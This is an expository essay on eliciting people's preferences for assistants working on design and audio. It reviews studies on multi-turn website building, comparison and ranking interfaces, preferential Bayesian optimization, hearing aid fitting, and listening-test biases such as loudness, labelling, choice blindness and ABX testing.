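Interface designers have the same trouble. For *Leveraging Multimodal LLM for Inspirational User Interface Search*, Park, Song and colleagues (2025) interviewed three professional designers and three design students about how they look for examples. The designers wanted screens that matched their own in purpose, audience or mood, but existing search tools rarely covered all of these. Some sites returned screens that looked alike but served different purposes, while a site organized by function had no filter for whether a design felt professional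 or playful. An assistant given a screenshot of a banking app should therefore ask the designer whether she likes the colors, the order of the steps or the serious tone.

People often can't describe the result they want fully at the start because they can't yet picture it. One student told Park and colleagues that she works out what to put on a screen, and where, by looking at other screens that do the same job. A long questionnaire beforehand would have revealed little, because she needed the examples to form the picture. An assistant may have to show her a rough version before she can say what she wants.

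### Requests that get lost along the way

Even when the person knows what she wants, an assistant can lose part of it over several rounds. *FRONTALK* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 conversations about building websites, each ten requests long. A language model played the user and adapted each planned request to the current state of the site. It either wrote the request, sketched it or marked up a screenshot. An AI agent then clicked through the finished sites and ran 3,676 small tests, such as whether every comment had a "Like" button.

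Ten of the 12 models that accept images passed fewer tests when the request was drawn instead of written. GPT-4o fell from 56.0% of tests passed to 55.0%, and GLM-4.5V fell from 35.2% to 7.9%. Claude 4 Sonnet improved from 45.5% to 59.3%. The most common mistake was to copy the drawn layout without making it work, for example by adding navigation arrows that did nothing.

Part of the gap came from poor drawings. When Wu and colleagues checked the simulated user's requests, the drawings matched the intended request 76% of the time and the written versions 98%. A newer model raised the figure for drawings to 95%. Given the newer model's drawings, Qwen3-VL-30B passed 53.1% of the tests, up from 39.1% and close to the 54.1% it passed with written requests. Two other models improved less. A designer's safest course is probably to mark the place on a screenshot and write next to it what should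 happen there.

To measure how much earlier work was lost, the researchers calculated a forgetting rate:

forgetting rate = 1 − (earlier tests still passing at the end ÷ earlier tests passing when first built)

If 30 tests from earlier rounds passed at the time and 24 still pass at the end, the forgetting rate is 20%. With written requests, the rate ranged from 4.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 46.9% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B. In a typical failure, two requests affected the same part of the page and the model replaced the earlier feature instead of adding to it. These models date from 2025 or before, so current ones may well forget less.

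Repeating all the earlier instructions cut GPT-4o's forgetting rate from 21.4% to 6.3%. Using an agent to test the site against every earlier request and then rebuilding it cut the rate to 0.4%. When the agent checked only the newest request, the rate was still 16.1%. An assistant should therefore keep a list of what the person has asked for and approved, and review the whole list after each change. In a studio, the assistant can confirm that the bass is still at the agreed level, but the producer has to listen again to know whether the vocal still sounds intimate.

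Wu and colleagues also tested simulated users who volunteered less. When the user gave details only in answer to direct questions, GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 56.0% to 23.9%. When the user stated only minimal requirements and then chose among options the model produced, it fell to 16.4%. These users had the same number of turns as the ordinary user, so each turn spent asking or choosing left one fewer for building. A choice between two options also gives the model very little information, and each website had about 37 tests to pass.

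These simulated users knew exactly what they wanted, so they could answer any question the model asked. A producer may not know whether she wants more low end until she hears it, so questions won't always work better than options. A reasonable compromise is to ask about whatever she can put into words and offer options for what she has to hear.

### Two readings of "warmer"

The assistant can clarify the producer's request for a warmer vocal in a minute or two. It can first ask whether she has a song in mind whose vocal has the warmth she wants. If she names one, it should ask whether she likes the tone of the voice, the space around it, or how steady and close it sounds. If she likes the tone, the equalizer is a sensible place to start. Space would point to reverb, and steadiness to compression.

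At least two readings are still plausible. The voice may be too thin, in which case the assistant could raise a broad band around 250 hertz by two decibels and leave the treble alone. Or it may have enough body but sound too sharp, in which case the assistant could lower everything above about 3,000 hertz by two decibels and leave the 250-hertz region alone. An expert-made table that Stylianou and colleagues gave one of their models treats "warm" as both more bass and less treble. Making both changes may work, but if the producer dislikes the result, neither she nor the assistant will know which one to undo.

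The assistant can't use a meter to tell which reading is right, because both changes shift the balance of the voice toward the low end. It can instead ask her, "Does the voice sound too thin, or too sharp?" If she isn't sure, it can play the same chorus both ways, with the guitars in and at matched loudness, and ask which is closer to what she wants. She may find that the boost makes the words muddy or that the cut makes the singer sound dull. If neither version is closer, the problem may not be the equalizer, and the assistant should go back to reverb and compression before it tries larger boosts.

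Before settling on a version, the assistant should ask what must not change. Suppose she prefers the cut but wants to keep the singer's breath before each line. Much of that breath is high-frequency sound, so lowering everything above 3,000 hertz would weaken it. The assistant could instead lower only the range from 3,000 to 5,000 hertz and add the breath to its list of things to protect. When she asks for a brighter chorus an hour later, it can check whether the new edit would undo that cut and, if so, tell her before making the change.

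Following the full procedure for every two-decibel edit would be tiresome. When a change is small and easy to reverse, the assistant can pick the more likely interpretation of her request, tell her which one it picked, and let her respond to the sound.

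## Asking for judgments: ratings, comparisons and rankings

When the assistant plays the chorus two ways and asks the producer which is closer to what she wants, it is using a paired comparison. It could also play one version and ask for a score out of ten, play five and ask her to put them in order, or give her a slider to move until the voice sounds right. A designer working on a photo could pick from a screen full of small copies, each with different colors. These formats differ in how much work they require of the person and how much the assistant learns from each answer.

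### Scores, choices and rankings

Koyama, Sato and Goto (2020), in *Sequential Gallery for Interactive Visual Design Optimization*, argue that people can't score results reliably, even though a 7 out of 10 seems to carry more information than a choice between two versions. To rate a photo 7, a person has to imagine how much better it could look, and someone new to the editing software doesn't know. Her scale may also drift, or the first few versions may fix it for the rest of the session. Choosing between two versions avoids most of these problems because she can see both.

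A score describes only one version. Li, Liao and Holz (2025) point out in *Efficient Visual Appearance Optimization by Learning from Prior Preferences* that a choice from a set compares the winner with every other version in it. They note that systems of this kind rarely rely on scores, except when people can't look at several versions together, such as while driving.

Ou, Mayer and colleagues (2026) compared the formats directly in *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*. They wrote the paper in 2022 but published it in 2026, so its text summarizer is old. However, the study is about how people answer questions, which has probably changed much less.

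The researchers collected data from 635 people online and kept 360, after excluding those who answered too quickly or gave inconsistent details about themselves. Half of the 360 helped a program summarize news articles, and half helped it improve the colors of photos. The program had four settings for articles and five for photos. Each person used one of six interfaces. Two interfaces had rating sliders, either for one version at a time or for several at once. With a third, people chose between two versions or declared a tie. With the other three, they ranked several versions, either without ties, with ties, or with distances. To rank with distances, they placed each version on a scale from "Terrible" to "Excellent", which allowed ties and recorded how far apart the versions were as well as their order. Every interface had an "I don't know" option.

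Each person worked on three articles or three photos. For the first four rounds, the program showed a wide range of versions. After that, it chose new ones based on the person's answers, and people could stop whenever they were satisfied, up to a limit of 20 rounds.

Rating one version at a time did worst. People needed more rounds than when choosing between two, and they took longer over each version. Ranking took longer per round than choosing between two, as expected with more to look at, but Ou and colleagues report no clear difference in the time per version. They give statistical comparisons rather than times in seconds, so it's hard to say how much time a producer would save.

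They recommend ranking with distances when a program can ask only a few questions, and choosing from a pair when speed matters most. The case for ranking with distances is fairly good for photos. The score the program inferred from people's answers was higher than with the other rankings or pairs, and participants felt they had given clearer feedback than with pairs (83 against 69 out of 100).

The case for ranking with distances over choosing between pairs is weaker for news summaries. The paper's text puts ranking ahead, but its table of estimates shows a higher inferred score for pairs. Estimated satisfaction on summaries was 65 out of 100 for ranking and 69 for pairs. On photos it was 60 and 58, and neither difference is statistically clear. The text and tables are also inconsistent about whether ranking photos took longer per version than choosing between two. The study gives an assistant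 good reason to avoid single ratings, but much less reason to prefer rankings to pairs.

An assistant should offer both "no difference" and "I don't know" as answers, because they mean different things. If the producer hears no difference between two vocals, the change between them is too small to matter to her. If she doesn't know which she prefers, perhaps because one is warmer and the other clearer, the change may matter a lot. In the study, people who had to rank without ties ticked "I don't know" more often than people who could declare a tie, so some of them probably meant "no difference".

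Participants didn't find "I don't know" especially helpful. Its average usefulness ratings ranged from 22 to 47 out of 100 across the five interfaces that showed more than one version. Ou and colleagues still consider it crucial to let people give both kinds of answer, and that seems right, because people without those options have to invent a preference. The researchers' program discarded both kinds because its method couldn't use them. They suggest that a better method could stop exploring settings when the person sees no difference between them.

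### From choices to utilities

A list of choices doesn't yet tell the assistant how much the producer likes each version. Researchers usually assume that every version has a latent utility, an unobserved score that a statistical model gives it to explain her choices. The Bradley-Terry model connects the utilities of two versions, uA and uB, to the chance that she picks A:

probability of preferring A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(uA − uB)))

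Equal utilities give a probability of 50%. If she prefers A 75% of the time, the gap between the utilities is the natural logarithm of 75 ÷ 25, or about 1.1. If she prefers it 90% of the time, the gap is about 2.2.

Only the differences between utilities affect the probabilities. Adding ten to every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a utility of 3 means nothing by itself. This is another reason for caution about the inferred scores in Ou and colleagues' study, because the program calculated them from different kinds of answers.

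The model predicts results for pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose the producer prefers A to B 75% of the time, and B to C 75% of the time. The two gaps in score add up to 2.2, so the model predicts that she will prefer A to C 90% of the time. People sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The model treats such a loop as chance, although the producer may have listened for warmth in two of the comparisons and clarity in the third.

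The same idea covers a choice among several versions:

probability of choosing version i = exp(ui) ÷ the sum of exp(u) over all the versions shown

If one vocal has a utility 1.1 higher than two others that are equally good, she should choose it about 60% of the time.

### Too many versions to compare

At 30 seconds a pair, the producer could compare all 28 pairs of eight settings of a single control in about a quarter of an hour. Five controls with five levels each make 3,125 settings and almost 4.9 million pairs, which would take more than four and a half years of uninterrupted listening.

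Similar settings tend to sound similar. If she dislikes a boost of 6 decibels, she will probably dislike 5.5 as well, so the assistant needn't ask. Preferential Bayesian optimization uses this similarity to learn from a person's choices which settings they like and to pick the next versions to show them.

Before the first question, the program gives every possible setting the same expected utility and the same uncertainty, because there is no reason yet to favor any of them. This starting point, called the prior, includes an assumption about how quickly utility can change as the controls move. Most programs use a Gaussian process, a statistical model in which neighboring settings have closely related utilities and distant settings have nearly independent ones.

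When the program has no other information, it spreads its first versions widely over the possible settings. A producer may find some of them dreadful, but the program can use those judgments to learn which region of settings to avoid.

Each choice then changes the estimates. In a simplified case, the producer's ideal boost is either 2 or 5 decibels, with equal probability, and she picks her ideal over the other 75% of the time. If she picks 2 decibels, the probability that it is her ideal rises from 50% to 75%. If she picks it again, the probability rises to 90%. If she then picks 5 decibels, it falls back only to 75%, so one odd answer has a limited effect.

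The real program does a similar calculation for all the settings at once. It multiplies the prior by the Bradley-Terry probability of every choice she has made so far. Each choice therefore raises the estimated utility of the winner and its neighbors, lowers that of the loser and its neighbors, and reduces the uncertainty about both.

To decide what to show next, the program needs a rule that balances promising settings against unexplored ones. A common rule is to choose the setting with the highest expected improvement:

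expected improvement = average of max(0, utility of the new setting − utility of the best setting so far)

Expected improvement is the average gain over the current best setting, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each possible utility. A worse setting counts as zero gain, because the producer can keep the one she has. Suppose one setting is certain to be better than the current best by 0.1, and another is equally likely to be better or worse by 1. Their expected improvements are 0.1 and 0.5, so the program tries the riskier setting and plays it next to her current favorite.

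In practice, the cycle of choosing, updating and selecting usually repeats until the person stops it or the questions run out, though a program could also stop it when no setting offers much expected improvement. Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization*, assume that a person will typically answer about 50 questions. She can pick the best version even when all of them are bad, so the program can't tell from her choices alone whether she likes any of them. She needs a button for "I'm satisfied", and probably another for "none of these".

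The standard method also assumes that a producer's taste stays fixed during the session, but she may discover halfway through that she wants less low end than she thought. Nor does it account for the time and effort of making each version. *Consecutive Preferential Bayesian Optimization* (2025) illustrates this with a search for the best avocado toast, where every comparison requires making and eating toast. The remedy is to compare new versions with existing ones. If an assistant takes a minute to render a mix, pairing each new mix with an old one halves the wait.

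### Sliders and galleries

A choice between two versions provides at most one bit of information, while a choice among eight can provide three. Rajagopalan and colleagues use choices among several images to help people whose written prompts have stopped improving a generated image. In their example, a woman trying to recreate the street where she grew up can't describe what is still wrong with the picture, but she can tell which of several new pictures is closer. She can also pick more than one if each gets something right. To test their method, the researchers compared it with five others at reproducing a target picture that somebody had chosen. Thirty other people judged the results, and the new method did best. However, the judges could see the target, which isn't possible when it exists only in somebody's memory.

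A slider offers a whole range of versions in one question. *Sequential Line Search for Efficient Visual Design Optimization by Crowds* (Koyama, Sato and colleagues, 2017) splits a search over many controls into a series of searches with one slider. One end of the slider is the best version so far, and the other is the setting with the highest expected improvement. Moving the slider changes all the controls together. Suppose the producer's favorite vocal has a 2-decibel boost at 250 hertz and no treble cut, and the most promising new setting has a 4-decibel boost and a 2-decibel cut. Halfway along the slider, she would hear a 3-decibel boost and a 1-decibel cut. The program records the position she chooses as better than both ends, then sets up the next slider.

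The researchers tried this method on photo colors and the appearance of materials, and it needed fewer rounds than comparisons did. They designed it for crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, and imagined a "Crowdsource" button in design software. A designer who pressed the button would get a result that suited the crowd, which might not be what she wanted.

Sequential Gallery, the later system by Koyama, Sato and Goto, explores two directions at once. It shows 25 versions of a photo in a five-by-five grid, with the current best in the middle. The person clicks the version she likes most, and the grid zooms in around it to a quarter of the previous area. After four clicks, the program records her final choice as better than the center and corners of the original grid. It then lays out a new grid in different directions.

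The system adjusted 12 photo controls, and in one example the user was satisfied after four rounds. The researchers also used it to design human bodies with ten controls. Matching a description of a character in *The Maltese Falcon* took seven rounds, and making a Spider-Man took ten. They cut the grid to nine versions for bodies because people couldn't make out the details in smaller pictures. In simulations, the gallery found good settings in far fewer rounds than the single slider.

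Counting rounds understates the work the gallery requires, however. Four rounds take 16 clicks, each on a screen of 25 photos. A person can take in a screen of photos at a glance, but a producer has to hear vocals one after another. If each clip lasts ten seconds, one screen would take her over four minutes and a full round about 17. A slider suits sound better, if the software can change the vocal smoothly as she moves it.

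The program can also learn without asking anything. Koyama and Goto's *BO as Assistant* describes a program that watches a designer move the ordinary sliders, estimates her goal and offers suggestions that she can use or ignore. That would suit a producer who already knows her equalizer well and doesn't want to answer a series of questions.

### Starting from other people's choices

The early rounds of a search are the least efficient, because the program has no data yet on the person's preferences. Li and colleagues shortened this stage by using earlier people's choices. They kept a separate statistical model for each earlier session and used all these models to help select the first versions a new person saw. After each choice, the program gave more weight to the models that would have predicted it. It also gave the earlier sessions less weight overall as the new person made more choices.

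Keeping the models separate matters for a word like "warm". Cartwright and Pardo's participants disagreed so much about its meaning that an average of their settings would have suited few of them. With separate models, the program can look for earlier people who share the new person's idea of warmth.

Li and colleagues tested this with 36 people who adjusted landscape pictures using the same 12 photo controls. Twelve people worked without help from earlier sessions and aimed for themes such as "warm" and "golden hour". Another 12 had that help and aimed for the same themes, and the remaining 12 had it but aimed for new themes, such as "vintage" and "winter". Each person had 15 rounds per picture.

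| Group | Average rounds until satisfied | Pictures with a satisfactory result |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier sessions | 9.54 | 76.6% |
| Earlier sessions, same themes | 5.86 | 97.4% |
| Earlier sessions, new themes | 7.41 | 95.8% |

Using the earlier sessions reduced the number of rounds by 39% for the same themes and 22% for new ones. The real reduction is probably larger, because the averages leave out pictures that never satisfied the person, and the group without help had many more of those. The groups were small, and people may differ in what they consider "satisfactory", but the difference is big enough to take seriously. In a smaller trial with ten people and virtual room lighting, the average fell from 6.85 rounds to 4.05 for the same themes. Someone with unusual taste would presumably benefit less, because fewer earlier users would share it.

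### Hearing aids

Audiologists have worked on this problem longer than most software designers have. An audiologist can listen to a hearing aid herself, but only the wearer can hear how it sounds through their own damaged ear.

An audiologist fitting a hearing aid usually starts with an audiogram, a chart of the quietest sounds the person can hear at different pitches. A formula based on many people with similar hearing loss then prescribes how much to amplify each range of pitches. *Personalization of Hearing Aid Fitting Based on Adaptive Dynamic Range Optimization* (Ni, Akbarzadeh and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier findings that nearly half of users prefer settings other than the prescribed ones. Researchers have used paired comparisons to find those settings for almost half a century, according to *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches for the Personalization of Amplification* (Tasnim,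 Ni and colleagues, 2024). The method is simple, and the listener has to remember very little sound.

*Preferred Strength of Noise Reduction for Normally Hearing and Hearing-Impaired Listeners* (Houben, Reinten and colleagues, 2023) used paired comparisons to study a single setting, the strength of noise reduction. Noise reduction makes background chatter quieter but also distorts speech, and people differ in which bothers them more. Thirty people listened to sentences in noise with ten strengths of noise reduction, from none to a maximum cut of 18 decibels. The researchers asked them to imagine listening all day and to choose the sound they would prefer. Each person compared every pair twice in both orders, for a total of 180 comparisons, which took about an hour and a half.

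The median preferred strength of noise reduction rose with hearing loss, from 8.2 decibels for people with normal hearing to 11.6 for those with mild loss and 15.7 for those with moderate loss. But individual preferences varied widely, and hearing loss only roughly predicted them. When the researchers grouped people by their choices alone, six preferred no noise reduction, and the others preferred either an intermediate or a strong setting. All three groups included somebody with moderate hearing loss, so an audiologist who went by the audiogram would choose the wrong setting for some people.

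Houben and colleagues then estimated how many comparisons it takes to place somebody in the right group. They repeatedly drew small random samples from each person's answers and checked whether each sample put the person in the same group as all 180 answers did. For most people who preferred no noise reduction or a lot of it, 10 to 20 comparisons were almost always enough. People in the middle were harder to place, and eight of them needed more than 20 comparisons to reach an 80% chance of the right group, or never reached it.

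The researchers suggest that clinics use about 15 comparisons, which would take 5 to 10 minutes, and fall back on the middle setting if the answers are inconclusive. That seems reasonable, although the estimate is somewhat optimistic because the samples came from the same answers that had defined the groups. But the samples were random, and a program that chose each question based on earlier answers could need fewer. Two other people quit the study because they heard no difference between the sounds, and more comparisons would not have helped them.

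Fifteen comparisons are enough to choose one of three broad settings of one control, but finer adjustment of several controls takes many more. Ni and colleagues personalized the target loudness in five ranges of pitch for ten people with hearing loss. Each participant made 217 comparisons in one session, with a "same" button for ties. The researchers kept the session under two hours to avoid fatigue.

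In a later test, the ten people much preferred their personalized settings to the standard ones. The paper reports 830 choices to 86, but it describes only 30 pairs per person, which would give about a third as many choices, so the exact ratio is doubtful. The personalized settings did not harm the listeners' ability to recognize words.

Manufacturers have moved some of this work out of the clinic. With Widex's SoundSense Learn, a wearer compares pairs of settings in a phone app, and a program uses the answers to choose the next pair. Tasnim and colleagues describe a laboratory study in which 20 people with hearing loss used the app in 12 sound scenarios. Their adjustments significantly improved sound quality. Comfort improved in only some scenarios, and speech was not significantly clearer.

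That mixed result shows why the wording of a comparison matters. In another study in the same review, 20 people compared a manufacturer's standard setting with one that amplified less around 1,000 hertz. They liked the two equally overall, but preferred the standard setting for understanding speech and the reduced one for comfort. A single question about preference would have missed this difference. A producer might find one vocal warmer but still want to keep the other, so the assistant should ask both which is warmer and which she wants to use.

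Preference can also be a poor guide to what will help a person most. In a month-long trial, people who set their own hearing aids chose slightly less amplification than audiologists did and were more satisfied. Tasnim and colleagues warn that users often prefer too little amplification at first and tolerate more as they get used to it. Whether a wearer understands speech is a matter of fact that a word test can settle, and it would be a mistake to disregard the result because the wearer kept choosing comfortable settings.

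Even so, few clinics use paired comparisons routinely. Houben and colleagues cite a survey of 251 audiologists in which 58% set noise reduction to the manufacturer's default and 38% relied on their own expertise. They attribute the rare use of comparisons to a lack of time, since a clinic can't give every patient an hour and a half to adjust one control.

A phone app eases the problem because people can answer a few questions at a time, in the places where they have trouble hearing. Presets also help. One group in Tasnim and colleagues' review reduced a system with 24 controls to 15 presets, based on audiograms from a US health survey, and had a program search among them using paired comparisons. Fifteen presets make only 105 pairs, and a program that learns from each answer would need to ask about only some of them. The method has worked in simulations.

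### Choosing a format

The main considerations are how many controls there are, how long each version takes to produce, and whether the person can take in several versions at once. The table's advice about sound is partly inference, because most of the studies of rankings, sliders and galleries used images or text.

| Format | Tasks it suits | Tasks it doesn't suit |
|---|---|---|
| Rate one version | Collecting opinions from many people, or judging something while driving | Adjusting settings for one person over many rounds |
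| Choose between two | Vocals, hearing aids and other sounds, or any quick decision | Searching many controls with only a few questions |
| Rank several, with distances | Photos or short texts, when the assistant can ask only a few times | Long recordings, which are hard to keep in memory |
| Move a slider | Sounds or colors that the software can change instantly | Mixes or images that take a minute to produce |
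| Pick from a gallery | Photos with many controls | Sounds, or pictures whose details disappear at a small size |
| Watch ordinary adjustments | A skilled person who already uses the controls | A beginner who doesn't know which control to try |

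## Keeping the person's judgments reliable

Suppose the producer prefers the vocal with the 250-hertz boost to the one with the treble cut. She is sincere, but her choice may be a poor guide to what she wants. The boosted vocal may have been slightly louder, she may have heard it second, or she may have been listening for two hours. Most of these problems are easy to fix.

### Matching loudness

People tend to prefer the louder of two otherwise identical sounds. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had 15 listeners compare spoken sentences with the same recordings turned up by 6 decibels. The louder clips won 61% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. This effect is modest but large enough to distort a close comparison. However, it comes from only 12 pairs of clips, and the originals were fairly quiet, so the louder ones may have been easier to follow.

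Most equalizer changes alter loudness as well as tone. A boost adds energy and a cut removes it, so a listener may prefer the boosted vocal because it is louder, not because it is warmer. Before playing the two versions, the assistant should measure both in LUFS, a standard loudness unit that gives more weight to the frequencies people hear best, and turn the louder one down to match. *Automatic Audio Equalization with Semantic Embeddings* (2026) describes a listening test that matched the loudness of every clip this way so that people would judge only the tone.

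The assistant should match the loudness of the vocal track and leave the guitars unchanged, because matching the whole chorus would still leave the boosted vocal louder relative to the guitars. Matching by meter is only approximate. For *Voice quality in affect cueing*, researchers needed voices of different qualities to sound equally loud. They considered equal measured intensity unsatisfactory, so they had listeners choose the best match by ear from versions 1 decibel apart. If one vocal still seems louder to the producer, she can do the same in a few seconds. If she asked for a louder vocal, the assistant should keep the difference.

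### Hiding the labels

If the files are called "original" and "AI revision", the producer may favor one before she hears either. People often rate a song or picture lower when they believe AI made it, though someone who has just bought an AI plug-in might rate it higher.

Expectations can also make people perceive differences that aren't there. *Can You Trust Your Ears?*, an Audio Engineering Society paper, reviewed 15 years of published blind listening tests. In every test that allowed the analysis, listeners were strongly inclined to report a difference in quality between two identical sounds.

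The assistant should therefore call the versions "1" and "2" and reassign the numbers at random for each comparison. It should also close the equalizer window and avoid remarks like "Here's the warmer one," since a visible curve or a hint would reveal which version is playing. The safest option is a double-blind test, in which the assistant doesn't know the order either. A small program can shuffle the clips and keep the key until the end.

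The assistant can include a few pairs of identical clips to see how much of the person's preference is guesswork. It should tell her beforehand that some pairs may be identical and let her answer "no difference". If she keeps preferring one of two identical clips, the assistant shouldn't rely on a clip's narrow win in other comparisons.

### Order, fatigue and getting used to a sound

Playing each pair of clips in both orders shows whether the producer is choosing by position. She is if she picks the second clip both when it has the boost and when it has the cut. In their hearing-aid study, Houben and colleagues also gave each listener 20 practice comparisons and discarded the answers, which kept the confusion of the first few minutes out of the results.

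Ratings also depend on what else is in the test. *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers kept the reference sounds the same but varied the quality of the other samples, and the scores changed. A vocal that gets an 8 among rough demos could easily get a 6 among finished records, so the assistant shouldn't compare scores from different sessions.

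Tired listeners are less consistent, and the simplest remedy is to stop early. The researchers kept the equalizer test short to prevent fatigue, and all eight participants finished within 15 minutes. In a longer session, the assistant can repeat an early pair near the end. If the producer reverses her choice, she may be tired, or she may have changed her mind, which Ou and colleagues note can happen during a search. The assistant can't tell which from her answers alone, so it should suggest a break and ask again rather than average the two choices.

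People also get used to sounds. In *Effects of Adaptive Non-linear Frequency Compression in Hearing Aids*, 29 people rated sounds in five sessions with three settings of a feature that moves high-pitched sounds down to where the wearer can hear them. Their satisfaction with loudness rose from the first session to the last and did not differ significantly between settings. An audiologist who tried one setting in the first session and another in the fifth could have credited the second setting with an improvement that came from time or practice. Similarly, a producer who has heard a harsh vocal 40 times may have stopped noticing the harshness, so she should listen again the next morning, before she hears anything else.

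### Headphones, rooms and screens

The producer judges what she hears, which depends on her equipment. Listeners tend to choose slightly more bass with loudspeakers than with headphones, and people who like more bass also tend to listen at higher volumes. A vocal that sounds warm on her studio speakers could sound thin through a phone.

The producer should make the detailed comparisons on one familiar system at one volume, then check the version she prefers wherever people will play the song, which for most songs includes at least cheap earbuds and a car. A designer also has to check work where people will see it. Sunlight can wash out pale gray text that was easy to read in a dim office, and a poster that looks balanced on a laptop may have a date that people can't read from across a street. If two settings lead to different choices, neither judgment is wrong. The producer has to decide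 which listeners matter more, or look for a version that is acceptable in both settings.

### Choice blindness

People sometimes accept and defend a choice they didn't make. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. Each person saw 15 pairs. For three of them, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

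Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time, and at most 26% when swaps they reported noticing afterwards are included. They were no better at noticing swaps between very different faces than between similar ones. They explained the swapped choices with as much confidence, detail and feeling as their real ones, and some cited features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

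Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2010), in *Magic at the marketplace*, repeated the trick with 180 shoppers at a Swedish supermarket. Each shopper tasted two jams and smelled two teas, and the experimenters swapped either the jams or the teas by flipping jars that had a lid and a hidden compartment at each end. Shoppers detected 33.3% of the jam swaps and 32.2% of the tea swaps. Those figures include people who said only that the sample seemed stronger or sweeter the second time. Shoppers detected no more than half the swaps even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

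Other researchers have found the effect too, but detection rates vary a lot. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* describes a computerized version in Singapore in which 32 people noticed 16.9% of the swaps at the time. By the end, after a general question about problems with the task, 75% had mentioned at least one swap. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, 60 people detected 34% of swaps between neutral faces and 18% between sad ones.

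The main criticism is that many participants notice the swap and don't mention it. BPS Research Digest reported Johansson's reply that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They had 41 people choose between color photographs on a computer, swapped eight of the choices, and measured the participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked the participants to pick out the swapped pairs from a sheet.

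Participants had objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. They later identified 83% of the swaps they had let pass, and rarely picked pairs that hadn't been swapped. At the first swap, only ten of the 41 spoke up, but 31 identified it later. Participants' pupils had also widened at swaps they didn't mention. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key, and most of those who never objected thought the swaps were part of the experiment.

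The result was weaker with black-and-white faces like those in the original study. The 23 people who saw these faces later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. They may have missed the rest or forgotten them, since unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. Grassi and colleagues also caution that their findings may not fully apply to experiments with card tricks. Choice blindness therefore looks less common than the first studies suggested, but these results don't show that everybody notices the swaps.

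If the producer's assistant loads the wrong vocal by mistake, the producer may not notice, or she may notice and assume she misremembered. The assistant shouldn't treat her silence, or even a convincing explanation of why she likes the vocal, as approval. It should save the exact settings of the version she picked, play it back, and ask, "Is this the one you chose?" Asking invites her to object, which the experimenters deliberately avoided doing. A general reminder to be careful may not help as much. In *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions*, warnings helped people detect swaps sooner but didn't increase the share they detected.

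### Asking why can change the answer

Knowing why the producer prefers one vocal could help an assistant make the next edit, but asking for her reasons before she chooses may change her choice.

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, had 49 college students rate five strawberry jams. Some first wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam. Those students' ratings agreed less with trained tasters' ratings than the other students' did (a correlation of 0.11 compared with 0.55), according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*.

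Experts' taste is a questionable standard for what someone else should like, so a later experiment used the participants' own satisfaction. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 women five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of which were photographs of cats. About half the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the rest wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then chose a poster to take home while no one was watching.

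Among the women who hadn't given reasons, 95% took a painting, compared with 64% of those who had. About 25 days later, the women who had given reasons were less satisfied with their posters than the others. Wilson and colleagues suggest that people write down whatever reasons are easiest to put into words, and that it is easier to say what is funny about a cat on a rope than what is appealing about a Monet. On their account, people then choose the poster their reasons support, but their original taste returns once they forget the reasons.

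The evidence is suggestive, but too weak to justify a rule against thinking. The poster study was small, and its effects were clearest among people who had taken few art courses, so an experienced producer might be less affected. According to the MIT Press Reader, most of the jam tasters wrote their reasons only after trying all five jams, when they could have mixed up the tastes. They may also have adjusted their ratings to match those reasons. Five people who gave reasons right after each jam agreed with the experts more closely, but five is too small a sample to be conclusive.

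To avoid this, the assistant should ask her to choose first and give her reasons afterwards. It can still ask her to concentrate on how the vocal sounds, because Wilson and colleagues cite evidence that attending to a feeling without explaining it doesn't disrupt people's attitudes in the same way.

### How it sounds, why, and tomorrow

A person is a strong authority on how something seems to her now, so the assistant should accept the producer's word that the vocal sounds harsh. If she hears a difference between two identical files, she is wrong about the files but may be right that they seemed different to her, perhaps because she focused on the voice the first time and the guitars the second.

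Her explanation of why the chorus sounds harsh is less reliable than her judgment that it does. People in the face experiments gave fluent reasons for choices they hadn't made, so fluency isn't evidence that a reason is accurate. If she blames the reverb, the assistant should treat that as a promising guess and play the chorus with the reverb off. If it still sounds harsh to her, something else is the cause, and her original complaint is as valid as before.

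The person can also be wrong when she predicts what she will prefer tomorrow. The women with the humorous posters liked them when they chose them. If a producer says she will never want the old vocal back, that helps the assistant understand what she wants tonight, but it should still keep the old vocal.

### The ABX test

An ABX test checks whether the producer can hear a change at all. She and the assistant may need to know this when comparing two export formats, or when deciding whether a half-decibel cut is worth discussing. She can play version A and version B, knowing which is which, and a clip called X, which a program has randomly set to one of them. She says whether X is A or B. The program then randomly sets X again, and she repeats this a fixed number of times.

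Suppose she gets 12 out of 16 right. If she were guessing, each answer would have a 50% chance of being right, so all 65,536 possible sequences of right and wrong answers would be equally likely. Of these, 1,820 have exactly 12 right answers, 560 have 13, 120 have 14, 16 have 15 and one has 16:

probability of 12 or more right = 2,517 ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.038

A guesser would do this well about once in 26 tests, so the result is fairly good evidence that she can hear a difference. Eleven right would be weak evidence, because a guesser would do at least that well with probability 0.105. She has to fix the number of trials beforehand, because somebody who stops as soon as she is ahead, or keeps only the best of several tests, will pass too often. A guesser who takes five tests will pass at least one about 18% of the time.

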